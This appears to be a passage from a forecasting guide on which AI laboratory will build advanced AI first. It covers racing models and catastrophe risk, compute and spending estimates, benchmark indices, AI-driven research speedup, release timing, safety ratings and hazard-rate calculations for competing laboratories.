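Three identical laboratories each choose a fixed share of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. Each spends another 5% on safety research and the rest on serving customers. Each laboratory's compute doubles every six months whatever it chooses. Faster research ends the period sooner but leaves less time to learn about safety, which raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning it.

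A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger enough. Gan calls the reduction V and measures it in cumulative hazard, the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the whole period. If a common rule moves all the laboratories together, delay is worthwhile when

V ≥ r,

where r is the cost of waiting, 0.25% a month. For a laboratory in a race, the condition is

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

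N is the number of laboratories, κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three laboratories, κ at 7.5% a month and π at one half, the racing laboratory demands a reduction of about 8.3%, or 33 times as much. It multiplies r by three because it counts only a third of the danger its own research adds. The rest of the difference comes from its fear of losing the prize to a rival.

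| Case | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One laboratory slows down alone | 0.06% for that laboratory, 35% for its rivals | 69 months for that laboratory, about 20 for its rivals | 57% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

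A laboratory that slows down alone achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would bring, and Gan's equation for arrival dates implies that it would finish about four years after its rivals. Milder restraint causes a much shorter delay. If a laboratory halves its research share from 50% to 25%, it finishes only four months later, after 22 months instead of 18, because its compute keeps growing.

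The accord does not slow the race in this model because each laboratory may still choose its own research share and gains as much as before from speeding up. Audits can lead the laboratories to spend more on safety, but that encourages them to race harder. When Gan raised every laboratory's safety share to 25%, the racing laboratories increased their research share to 75%. The risk fell from 75% to about 54%, whereas it was about 4% with the same safety share under a common rule.

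Most of the model's inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 50% research share is Gan's choice. Gan then set κ so that racing laboratories would choose 50%. The model therefore doesn't provide evidence that a real race would take 18 months. The 69 months is a result, but it depends on these inputs and on others that nobody has measured, such as how quickly safety research produces results. If a full-speed takeoff takes 36 months, the common rule stretches the period to 84 months. If it takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes the laboratories choose 50%.

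The direction of the results is more useful to a forecaster than the numbers. The model shows how a binding rule can change the answer from one of the laboratories to "nobody", but it can't show which laboratory would be first if they raced, because the laboratories are identical. If the takeoff period began in January 2028, racing laboratories would finish in the middle of 2029. Under the common rule they would finish in late 2033, and a forecast with a deadline of 2030 would resolve as "nobody".

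In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that, without a rule, fear of a catastrophe won't slow the laboratories, although some forecasters expect it to. In Tan's model, two players compete for a prize, the loser gets almost nothing, and a catastrophe harms both equally, whoever causes it. Each player faces the same danger whether it deploys first or waits for its rival to deploy, so the danger doesn't affect its choice. In Gan's model, laboratories do respond to danger, because each can reduce the total by slowing its own research. OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's delay fit Gan's assumption better, although both were short enough that neither company had to give up the race.

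### Whether publishing a comparison changes the race

Laboratories can learn from a published comparison how close their rivals are, and under one well-known model this could be dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined several teams, each with a randomly assigned capability and a safety level that it chooses between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the team's safety level.

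Suppose there are two teams, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. One has a capability of 2.0 and the other 1.7, and both know it. The leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3, because with any more its rival could overtake it by abandoning precautions. At that level, the chance of disaster is 70%. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader could be completely safe.

The average danger depends on what the teams know and on how widely their capabilities vary. The model's equations give these probabilities of disaster for two such teams:

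| What the teams know | Capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 15% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 30% |

When capabilities vary widely, learning a rival's capability doubles the danger. Two teams that discover they are nearly level cut their precautions to almost nothing. A team that discovers it is far ahead can't offset this added risk, because it can't be more than completely safe. When capabilities vary little, no team gets far enough ahead to be completely safe, and knowing the rival's capability makes no difference on average.

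Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reached a different conclusion about secrecy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). As Gan summarises it, the paper models two firms that choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold and share the risk of disaster. The race can go on forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace.

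The two results assume different things about what competitors can do with the information. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams choose their precautions once, after chance has fixed their capabilities. They have no agreement to keep and cannot respond later, so they can use the information only to judge how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose their pace in a continuing contest, where a firm may hold back as long as it sees its rival doing the same and can speed up again if the rival cheats.

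Secrecy weakens that threat. Suppose a laboratory that secretly breaks a pacing agreement gains two percentage points in its chance of being first for every month before its rival notices, and loses six points when the agreement collapses. Breaking the agreement helps the laboratory only if it can hide the breach for more than three months. Monthly publication of capabilities would protect the agreement, but annual publication probably would not.

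The leading laboratories' situation now looks more like the continuing contest, since they release models every few months, watch one another and are discussing limits. The last months before a decisive system might be closer to the one-off race, because a laboratory that lost might have no chance to respond. Publishing capabilities could therefore help sustain restraint now but become more dangerous in those last months.

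Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used those figures to calculate that OpenAI's score had been improving about seven times faster since early 2026 than it had from 2022 to 2025. Anthropic responded within two weeks by publishing its own figures. This is weak evidence that openness by one laboratory encourages openness by another, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic also decided to train faster.

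An auditor could provide much of the benefit with less of the danger by confirming that each laboratory is below an agreed limit without publishing the scores. Rivals would learn that nobody was cheating, but not how close they were to one another. In Gan's model, if every laboratory immediately shared all its capability findings, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. A ranking, by contrast, shares no research methods, so it gives a trailing laboratory a reason to hurry without helping it catch up.

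If outsiders compare the laboratories using only public information, the laboratories will probably learn little that they couldn't work out themselves. The comparison may matter more to investors, job applicants and governments, who could strengthen whichever laboratory is ranked as the favourite.

### Learning that a laboratory has paused

A pause slows a laboratory down, but news of the pause can still be evidence that the laboratory is more likely to be first. OpenAI slowed Astra because it thought the model might be dangerously capable. A laboratory with weaker models would have had less reason to slow down.

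Suppose there is a 40% chance that Lab A has the strongest models. It has a 60% chance of pausing if it does, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Its chance of being first depends on both:

| | Lab A continues | Lab A pauses |
|---|---|---|
| It has the strongest models | 70% | 55% |
| It does not | 20% | 10% |

Before any news, Lab A's overall chance of being first is 35%. If the forecaster learns that Lab A has chosen to pause, the probability that it has the strongest models rises from 40% to 67%, and its chance of being first rises to 40%. If a government instead makes Lab A pause for reasons unrelated to its models, the forecaster learns nothing about them, and its chance of being first falls to 28%.

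Statisticians write the probability after learning of a pause as P(first | pause), and the probability after someone imposes one as P(first | do(pause)). A forecaster who writes "conditional on Lab A pausing" has to say which of these they mean. A regulator deciding whether to order a pause needs the probability after imposing one, while an investor who reads that a laboratory has stopped training needs the probability after learning of it. Gan's case of one laboratory slowing down describes an imposed change, so the investor can't use it to infer what a real laboratory's decision to pause reveals about its models.

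The suspension of Fable 5 falls between the two. The government was reacting to a report about a particular model, so its order could have been a sign that the model was unusually capable. But if weaker models could produce the same exploit, as Anthropic found, the order was weak evidence about Anthropic's position, and a forecaster should have treated it mostly as an imposed delay.

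## Weighing the evidence on each institution

A forecaster can start by comparing the institutions' computing power, because data centres are too large to hide and outsiders can measure them without a laboratory's help.

### Computing power and chip supply

The usual unit of computing power is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform the same number of operations per second. Computing power matters most for general models, which cost the most to train, and for automating AI research, because a laboratory still needs chips to run the experiments its AI proposes.

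Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on November 6, 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power, at a capital cost of $6.4 billion, and projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Its present capacity is about 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

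Epoch had no official figures. Xataka explains that Epoch counted and measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove, and inferred the power supply from that. Epoch then estimated the chips from Huawei's sales. The cooling equipment implied 286 megawatts once all four densely cooled buildings are running. Cross-checks gave 304 megawatts from the substation and 230 from the backup generators. An error as large as the differences between these estimates would hardly matter next to a 14-fold gap.

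But the estimate covers a single site, and China has many. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the computing power available to China in 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about 57 times Horinger's. ChinaTalk's *Not All Compute is Created Equal* estimates only 2.5 to 2.8 million. The two national estimates differ by more than the whole capacity of Colossus 2, so the exact total is uncertain. ChinaTalk also points out that China's chips are spread among fiercely competing companies, so a national total doesn't show how many any one laboratory can use.

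The owner of a site may not be its main user. A forecaster who credits all of SpaceX's chips to Musk's laboratory is counting many that SpaceX rents to rivals such as Anthropic.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued that China could make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many. Huawei would struggle to make that many, because advanced AI chips need a scarce kind of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from almost threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. This is good evidence against a Chinese laboratory building advanced AI first on domestic chips alone before 2029, but weaker evidence against Chinese laboratories in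 general, since they also import chips and rent them abroad.

More computing power has produced a surprisingly small lead. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports the Institute for Progress's estimate that the United States has about 16 times China's training compute. This should put American models about 13 months ahead, but they lead by about 6.5. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. (China rejects the accusation that its companies do this illicitly.) Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so each doubling adds roughly three months to the lead before any copying. At that rate, a laboratory with 50% more compute than a rival would be about two months ahead.

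### Spending, staff and data

Capital spending indicates who will have computing power later. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Goldman Sachs, as cited by Heffernan, projected that these four and Oracle would spend about $764 billion, compared with $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Money spent this year may not result in usable chips until 2028, since Huawei's buildings at Horinger took about two years to go from bare shell to full operation.

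By late October the five American companies had committed more than $3 trillion in contracts for future spending by Bloomberg's count, although that includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. The companies may not be able to keep raising their budgets at this pace. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI expected the largest data-centre companies' capital spending to exceed the cash their operations bring in by the end of the year.

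Ranking laboratories by company spending would wrongly put Amazon first, because Amazon's total includes warehouses and many of its data centres serve cloud customers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind likewise gets only part of what Alphabet spends. According to Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, answering users' requests takes about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026. Suppose that 80% of Alphabet's $205 billion goes on AI computing, that two-thirds of this serves users, and that cloud customers take half of the rest. Google DeepMind's researchers would then get about $27 billion of computing, or 13% of Alphabet's spending.

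An independent laboratory might match that. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, relays Financial Times figures that put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion in July and OpenAI's at over $40 billion in August. If Anthropic spent two-fifths of its revenue on computing for research, it would have $26 billion worth, about as much as Google DeepMind in the example. The 80%, the half and the two-fifths are invented, because the companies don't publish the split. A forecaster who uses spending as evidence also has to guess the split, and should disclose that.

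Research staff are harder to compare, and headcount means less each year as one person directs more AI agents. Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups with 31 people. Staff knowledge matters more than headcount, and job advertisements offer some clues about it. Epoch reviewed 1,604 advertisements from Chinese AI laboratories, though an advertisement shows only what a company wants to do.

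Data matters most where it is scarce, as in robotics and medicine. It is a less lasting advantage for language models, because anyone who can query a model can collect training data from it. If the Institute for Progress is right, such copying has halved the American lead.

### Composite indices

An index combines many tests into one score. Indexes are the most convenient evidence about general models, and the most often quoted when people say who is "ahead". Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, publishes one of the best-known indexes.

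The top model on one AI index changed twice in two weeks this autumn. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on October 28, when only selected users had access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, passed it with a score of 65, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. Google opened Carbon to everyone only on November 10, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so a stronger public model was already available. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on November 17. A day later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which scored slightly higher than Carbon but below Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models.

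The index showed Google in the lead on November 1 and Anthropic in the lead two weeks later. The change mostly reflected which company had released something most recently, since neither laboratory's staff, chips or methods can have changed much in that time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on more than 50 benchmarks and gives more weight to the harder ones. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its data to June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 to 161.00. At that rate, the lead is worth roughly eight days of progress, and it is far smaller than the uncertainty range Epoch AI gives each model, which is more than ten points wide.

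The two indices can rank models differently. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 57 to 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. On Epoch's index, Opus 4.6 is slightly ahead, by 155.6 to 155.1. Choosing an index means choosing which abilities count, so it can determine which company ranks first.

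Scores from different versions of an index are not comparable. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 in January, the best models scored about 50, compared with 73 on the previous version, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*. Tests can also contain mistakes. Epoch found errors in 42% of the problems in the main part of FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that correcting them raised the scores without changing the rankings much. Grading is another concern because AI models do some of it. In one Artificial Analysis test, which involves turning code into video, a Google model judges the entries, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

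For a particular target, the separate scores are often more useful than the total. Anthropic's figures, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, put Fable 5.2 first on FrontierSWE, a test of long programming jobs, with 69.9% against 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, Carbon leads with 53.9%, ahead of Fable's 51.4% and Astra's 41.4%. FrontierSWE is more relevant to automating AI research, and AutomationBench to selling an assistant to companies.

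### Task length and tests on real work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) gives approximate figures for each year's leading models.

| Year | Model | Length of task at 50% success |
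|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 6 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 12 hours |

This measure is easier to interpret than an index score, and it bears directly on automated research, which consists largely of long tasks. But the twofold gap between the last two rows overstates Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, because Opus 4.6 came out eight weeks after GPT-5.2. The task length models can manage has been doubling about every four months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At that rate, a model released eight weeks after GPT-5.2 should manage about 8 hours. The rest of the gap amounts to a lead of roughly two months, though this is uncertain because few test tasks are so long. A 50% success rate is also far below what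 a household robot or a public assistant would need.

Other tests use complete pieces of work. In MirrorCode, which Epoch developed with METR, models have weeks to rebuild real programs without seeing the original code. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the best score was 56% in July. The newsletter also introduced a test in which models repeatedly play a complicated board game, and Epoch saw little evidence that they learned from their mistakes. Whichever laboratory solves this problem will come much closer to AGI under a definition that requires long-term memory, like the one by Hendrycks and colleagues.

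On November 17, 2026, Epoch published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Epoch graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, and no model met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

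Hand grading probably revealed a real difference that the index missed. Benchmarks tend to have short answers that a computer can mark, whereas an employer also cares whether a report emphasises the right thing. For a target such as automated research, a 17-point difference on real research work should count for more than a tie on the index.

One employer is too small a sample to generalise from, though. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's own comparisons, which put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable's covers only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback model. On a test of legal work, Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable. OpenAI may well be the stronger candidate if the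 success condition limits cost or the tasks are mostly legal.

Recent evidence on robots is a reason to raise Anthropic's chances of building a robot controller, which looked poor for a laboratory without robots. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a simulation of a two-armed robot, and beat most systems built specially to control robots. The previous Fable model scored 27.6%. Google DeepMind's evidence is still better, because its Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS. A real factory has worn parts and bad lighting that a simulator may leave out.

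### How much AI speeds up a laboratory's research

A laboratory whose AI does much of its research could get far ahead of its rivals, so evidence of how much research each laboratory's AI does may matter more than any benchmark for predicting who will automate AI research. But nearly all of this evidence comes from the laboratories themselves.

Anthropic has published the most evidence. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models. Models can assess a great deal of work with little effort, but Epoch's November test found that they preferred their own output to better work by people, and the models rating Claude's contributions may have the same bias. The increase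 since February is more reliable than the 26% figure, provided that Anthropic used the same raters and instructions throughout.

Leading a quarter of the work is also different from speeding it all up. If Claude's 26% took no time at all and everything else went at its old pace, research would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The general rule is Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

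Here p is the share of the work that AI accelerates and s is how many times faster that share becomes. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses the law to argue that even a hundredfold speedup in some parts of research may hardly change the overall pace, because the slowest part limits it. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

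The law also helps reconcile two Anthropic figures that seem to conflict. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had raised their output about fourfold, according to gentic.news. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. These figures can both be true if AI makes staff four times as fast at less than two-thirds of the work and does nothing for the rest, because the overall speedup is then less than twofold. People may also overestimate their own gains, so the company's August figure is the safer one to use.

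Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new code by the summer, but code is a poor measure of research ability because most of the difficulty of research lies in deciding what to try. Anthropic tested this ability by asking Claude to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its best model chose better than the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, gentic.news reports. These figures may overstate the model's ability, since the researcher may have been most likely to go wrong at those points, but the improvement in five months is still considerable.

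Anthropic's rivals disclose whether their models have crossed capability thresholds that each company defines for itself. Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, citing OpenAI's safety documentation, that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model the company has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. According to FutureSearch, Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating machine-learning research as not reached. Google's thresholds may be higher than OpenAI's, so this difference doesn't show that Google is behind.

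A shared list of tasks would make such disclosures comparable. Epoch AI has drafted one with more than sixty AI research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. In October, Epoch judged that AI could not yet automate AI research, in a post subtitled ["Not yet, but it will claim otherwise"].

AI's effect on research speed matters for the ranking only if it differs between laboratories. If AI makes research 1.8 times as fast at one laboratory and 1.5 times as fast at another, the first works 20% faster than the second and gains a little over two months on it each year. Any laboratory may be able to use a rival's released models, so a lasting difference would have to come mainly from better internal models or better use of them.

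### Internal models and release dates

A release date shows only that a laboratory had a model by then, and how much earlier it had the model varies. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by March 2026, and the company announced it for selected partners in April. The public had no model from the Mythos line until Fable 5 came out on June 9, at least ten weeks after Anthropic's staff had one. At 14 points a year, ten weeks of progress is about 2.7 points on Epoch's index, nine times the gap between the two leading models in June.

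Companies also differ in their willingness to release models. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available in April while Anthropic was still restricting Mythos Preview. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) notes that nothing obliges a company to heed the outside evaluators who test its models, so the decision to release depends heavily on how much risk the company will accept. Epoch's index has no score for Mythos Preview, so OpenAI's lead that spring was only among the models Epoch could score. A company that is cautious about releasing models will look weaker than it is on any such index.

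Dating a model by its announcement instead of its release can change which company appears to be ahead. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024 and released it on April 16, 2025. In between, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on Epoch's index with a score of about 145. The released o3 scored 147. If o3 was already that good in December, OpenAI was ahead the whole time, and Google led only among released models. But OpenAI kept working on o3 after announcing it, so the December version may have been weaker.

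Results that need an unreleased model are better evidence than rumours about one. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, for example, shows what its internal model can do in mathematics. Axios's November report of staff anxiety about the strongest internal models is much vaguer evidence. It supports the view that both OpenAI and Anthropic have something well beyond their public models, but gives no reason to rank one above the other.

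Internal models therefore deserve the most weight when the target is automated research, and much less when it is a public assistant.

### Safety ratings

If the success condition requires safety, the forecaster also needs evidence about how carefully each company works. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff gathered public documents and companies' questionnaire answers, and a panel of outside experts graded eight companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very capable systems.

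Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. The other five companies (xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba) received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control systems that match or exceed people.

The gap between the top three and the rest is large enough to be informative, but a different panel could easily reverse the order of a C+ and a C. The grades are also a year old and predate Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause. More fundamentally, the panel graded policies and practices, so a company that publishes little gets a low grade even if its systems behave well. Incident records would be better evidence for a condition such as 10,000 supervised tasks without a serious incident, but they are also hard to compare, because a laboratory that looks harder for incidents will find more.

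### Whether a lead persists

Evidence about who is ahead today helps predict who will be first only if leads last. A simple test is to note which model ranked first in Epoch's index at the start of every January and July, and count how often the leader changed. The scores come from Epoch's mid-2026 data.

| Date | Leading model | Company |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI |
| January 2024 | GPT-4 | OpenAI |
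| July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic |
| January 2025 | o1 | OpenAI |
| July 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI |

Individual models lose the lead quickly, but companies have tended to keep it. The leading model changed in five of the six intervals, while the leading company changed in only two, and OpenAI was ahead on six of the seven dates. Epoch AI found that 17 models led between February 2024, when GPT-4 fell from first place, and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. In many of those changes, one OpenAI model replaced another.

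Small differences in method change the count. Google led briefly in the spring and autumn of 2025, but not on any of the seven dates. Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds tests. Fable 5 ranked first in June 2026, by 161 to 160 (ProPakistani, 2026), but a later recalculation put GPT-5.5 Pro narrowly ahead. With the June scores, Anthropic would lead in July 2026, and the leading company would have changed in three of the six intervals.

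Six intervals is a very small sample, and most of them come from a period when OpenAI had fewer strong competitors. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* presents the shorter leads since then as a sign of fiercer competition. The Artificial Analysis index also suggests this, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all taking first place during 2026. A company's current lead is therefore some evidence that it will still be ahead in six months, but weak evidence about who will build a system five years away.

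### Which evidence suits which target

The weights below are judgements. They assume that the success condition counts unreleased systems, except for the public assistant.

| Target system | Most weight | Some weight | Little weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI researcher | Research speedup; internal models; hand-graded research tasks | Computing power for research; task length | Parent company's spending; number of users |
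| Public assistant | Tests on real work; running cost; access to users | Composite indices; computing power for serving users | Unreleased models |
| Mathematics system | Computer-checked proofs; specialist staff | Internal general models | Composite indices; capital spending |
| Robot controller | Success rates in real workplaces; robot data | Simulated tests | Composite indices; length of software tasks |
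| System that yields an approved drug | Stage of clinical trials; partners | Laboratory data | Computing power; composite indices |
| Military or intelligence system | Contracts; clearances; access to secret data | Restricted models; chip supply | Public rankings |
| Brain emulation | Microscopes; wiring diagrams; recordings of living neurons | Computing power | Every test of language models |
| Any of these, if it must also be safe | Incident records; outside audits | Safety ratings | Speed of release |

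## Turning the evidence into probabilities

Evidence about chips, internal models and research speed can suggest which laboratory is ahead. To estimate how likely that laboratory is to build advanced AI first, a forecaster has to turn the evidence into a few numbers and combine them. The calculation below does this in four steps for three invented laboratories, A, B and C. It starts from very simple assumptions and then relaxes them.

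### Step 1: constant hazard rates

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose that A builds the target system at a rate of 10% a year, B at 6% and C at 4%, and that these rates never change. If the three laboratories' luck is independent, the rates add up, so the first success arrives at a rate of 20% a year. The chance that it belongs to a particular laboratory is that laboratory's share of the total:

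P(i is first) = h_i / H

Here h_i is laboratory i's rate and H is the sum of the rates. A's chance is 50%, B's is 30% and C's is 20%.

These figures assume that the race continues until somebody wins. If there is a deadline t years away, the forecaster multiplies the share by the chance that anyone has succeeded by then:

P(i is first by t) = (h_i / H) × (1 − e^(−Ht))

The formula, in which e is about 2.718, comes from economists' work on patent races. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modelled firms that each pay up front for research that finishes at a random date, with the first to finish winning the whole prize. Other economists soon varied the model, for example by letting firms pay for research as they go or change their effort over time.

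| Deadline | Somebody succeeds | A is first | A would succeed without rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18% | 9% | 10% |
| 5 years | 63% | 32% | 39% |
| 10 years | 86% | 43% | 63% |

Each of the three figures in the five-year row could be read as an answer to "How likely is advanced AI from A within five years?" The 63% is the chance that anyone in the field builds it by then. The 39% is A's chance of finishing within five years if no rival can get there first, and A's own engineers would naturally give this figure because they are thinking about their own project. Only the 32% is A's chance of being first by the deadline. The 50% share is A's chance of being first, assuming that somebody succeeds.

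Without rivals, the chance of succeeding within ten years would be 63% for laboratory A, 45% for B and 33% for C. These chances add up to 141%, so they can't be read as each laboratory's chance of succeeding first.

Medical researchers have made this mistake. *Accounting for the Competing Risk of Death to Predict Kidney Failure* (Al-Wahsh, Tangri and colleagues, 2021) followed 14,619 people in Alberta with severe kidney disease, many of whom died before their kidneys could fail. The standard method estimates the risks of kidney failure and death separately, each as if the other did not exist. Before the eighth year, the two estimates added up to more than 100%. Predictions for two years ahead were hardly affected, but at five years the standard method gave some patients aged 65 or over a 50% risk of kidney failure when the true figure was below 30%. The same error in an AI forecast is small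 over one year but large over a decade.

The mistake is common even among experts. Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, reviewed 50 studies from leading medical journals and found that 24 had used the standard method even though a competing event made it misleading. They also point out that a risk in a "virtual world" without the competing event depends on how one imagines removing that event. Ending lung cancer deaths with a new chemotherapy would not affect other causes of death, but ending them by getting people to stop smoking would also reduce heart disease.

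A's 39% has the same ambiguity. If B and C went bankrupt, A could hire their researchers and buy their chips, and its rate would rise above 10%. If they stopped because of a new law, A would probably have to slow down too.

A laboratory can also become more likely to be first without improving. If a regulator halves A's rate to 5%, B's chance of being first within five years rises from 19% to 21%, although B's rate stays at 6%.

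Nobody can observe these rates directly, but a forecaster can infer them from a probability. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that anybody succeeds within five years assumes a total rate of about 13.9% a year (0.693 divided by 5). If that person gives A half the total, A's rate is about 6.9% a year.

### Step 2: rates that change

Constant rates leave out the work a laboratory has already done. If A and a new company both have a rate of 10%, the formula gives them equal chances, even if A has been working for ten years. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, objects that such models are not properly models of races, because past effort matters in a race.

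Suppose that C has dropped out, A's rate stays at 10% a year, and B's rate starts at 5% and doubles every year, perhaps because B is adding chips faster. The chance that neither laboratory has succeeded by a given date is now e^(−R), where R is their combined rate accumulated up to that date.

| Deadline | A is first | B is first | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.2% | 6.6% | 84.2% |
| 2 years | 16.8% | 17.3% | 65.9% |
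| 3 years | 22.3% | 33.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 years | 27.0% | 66.5% | 6.5% |
| None | 27% | 73% | 0% |

A is the favourite if the deadline is a year away, but B is the clear favourite if there is no deadline. B's rate catches up with A's after 12 months, but A is more likely to have won by then, so B's chance of being first by the deadline overtakes A's only when the deadline is about 23 months away. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every fact and still name different winners if one is forecasting the next year and the other the next decade.

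B's 73% depends heavily on continued growth. If B's rate doubles every two years instead, its chance with no deadline is about 63%. If B's rate doubles only once, to 10%, and then stays there, A remains the narrow favourite at 51%. Forecasters who extrapolate a fast-growing laboratory's progress should therefore say how long they expect the growth to last.

Rates can also rise with experience. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, models firms whose chance of making a discovery grows with the time they have spent on research. If two firms use the same methods, the one that started earlier always has the better chance, though the later one may still win by luck. If the research has separate stages, the firm that is behind can take the lead by completing the first stage sooner.

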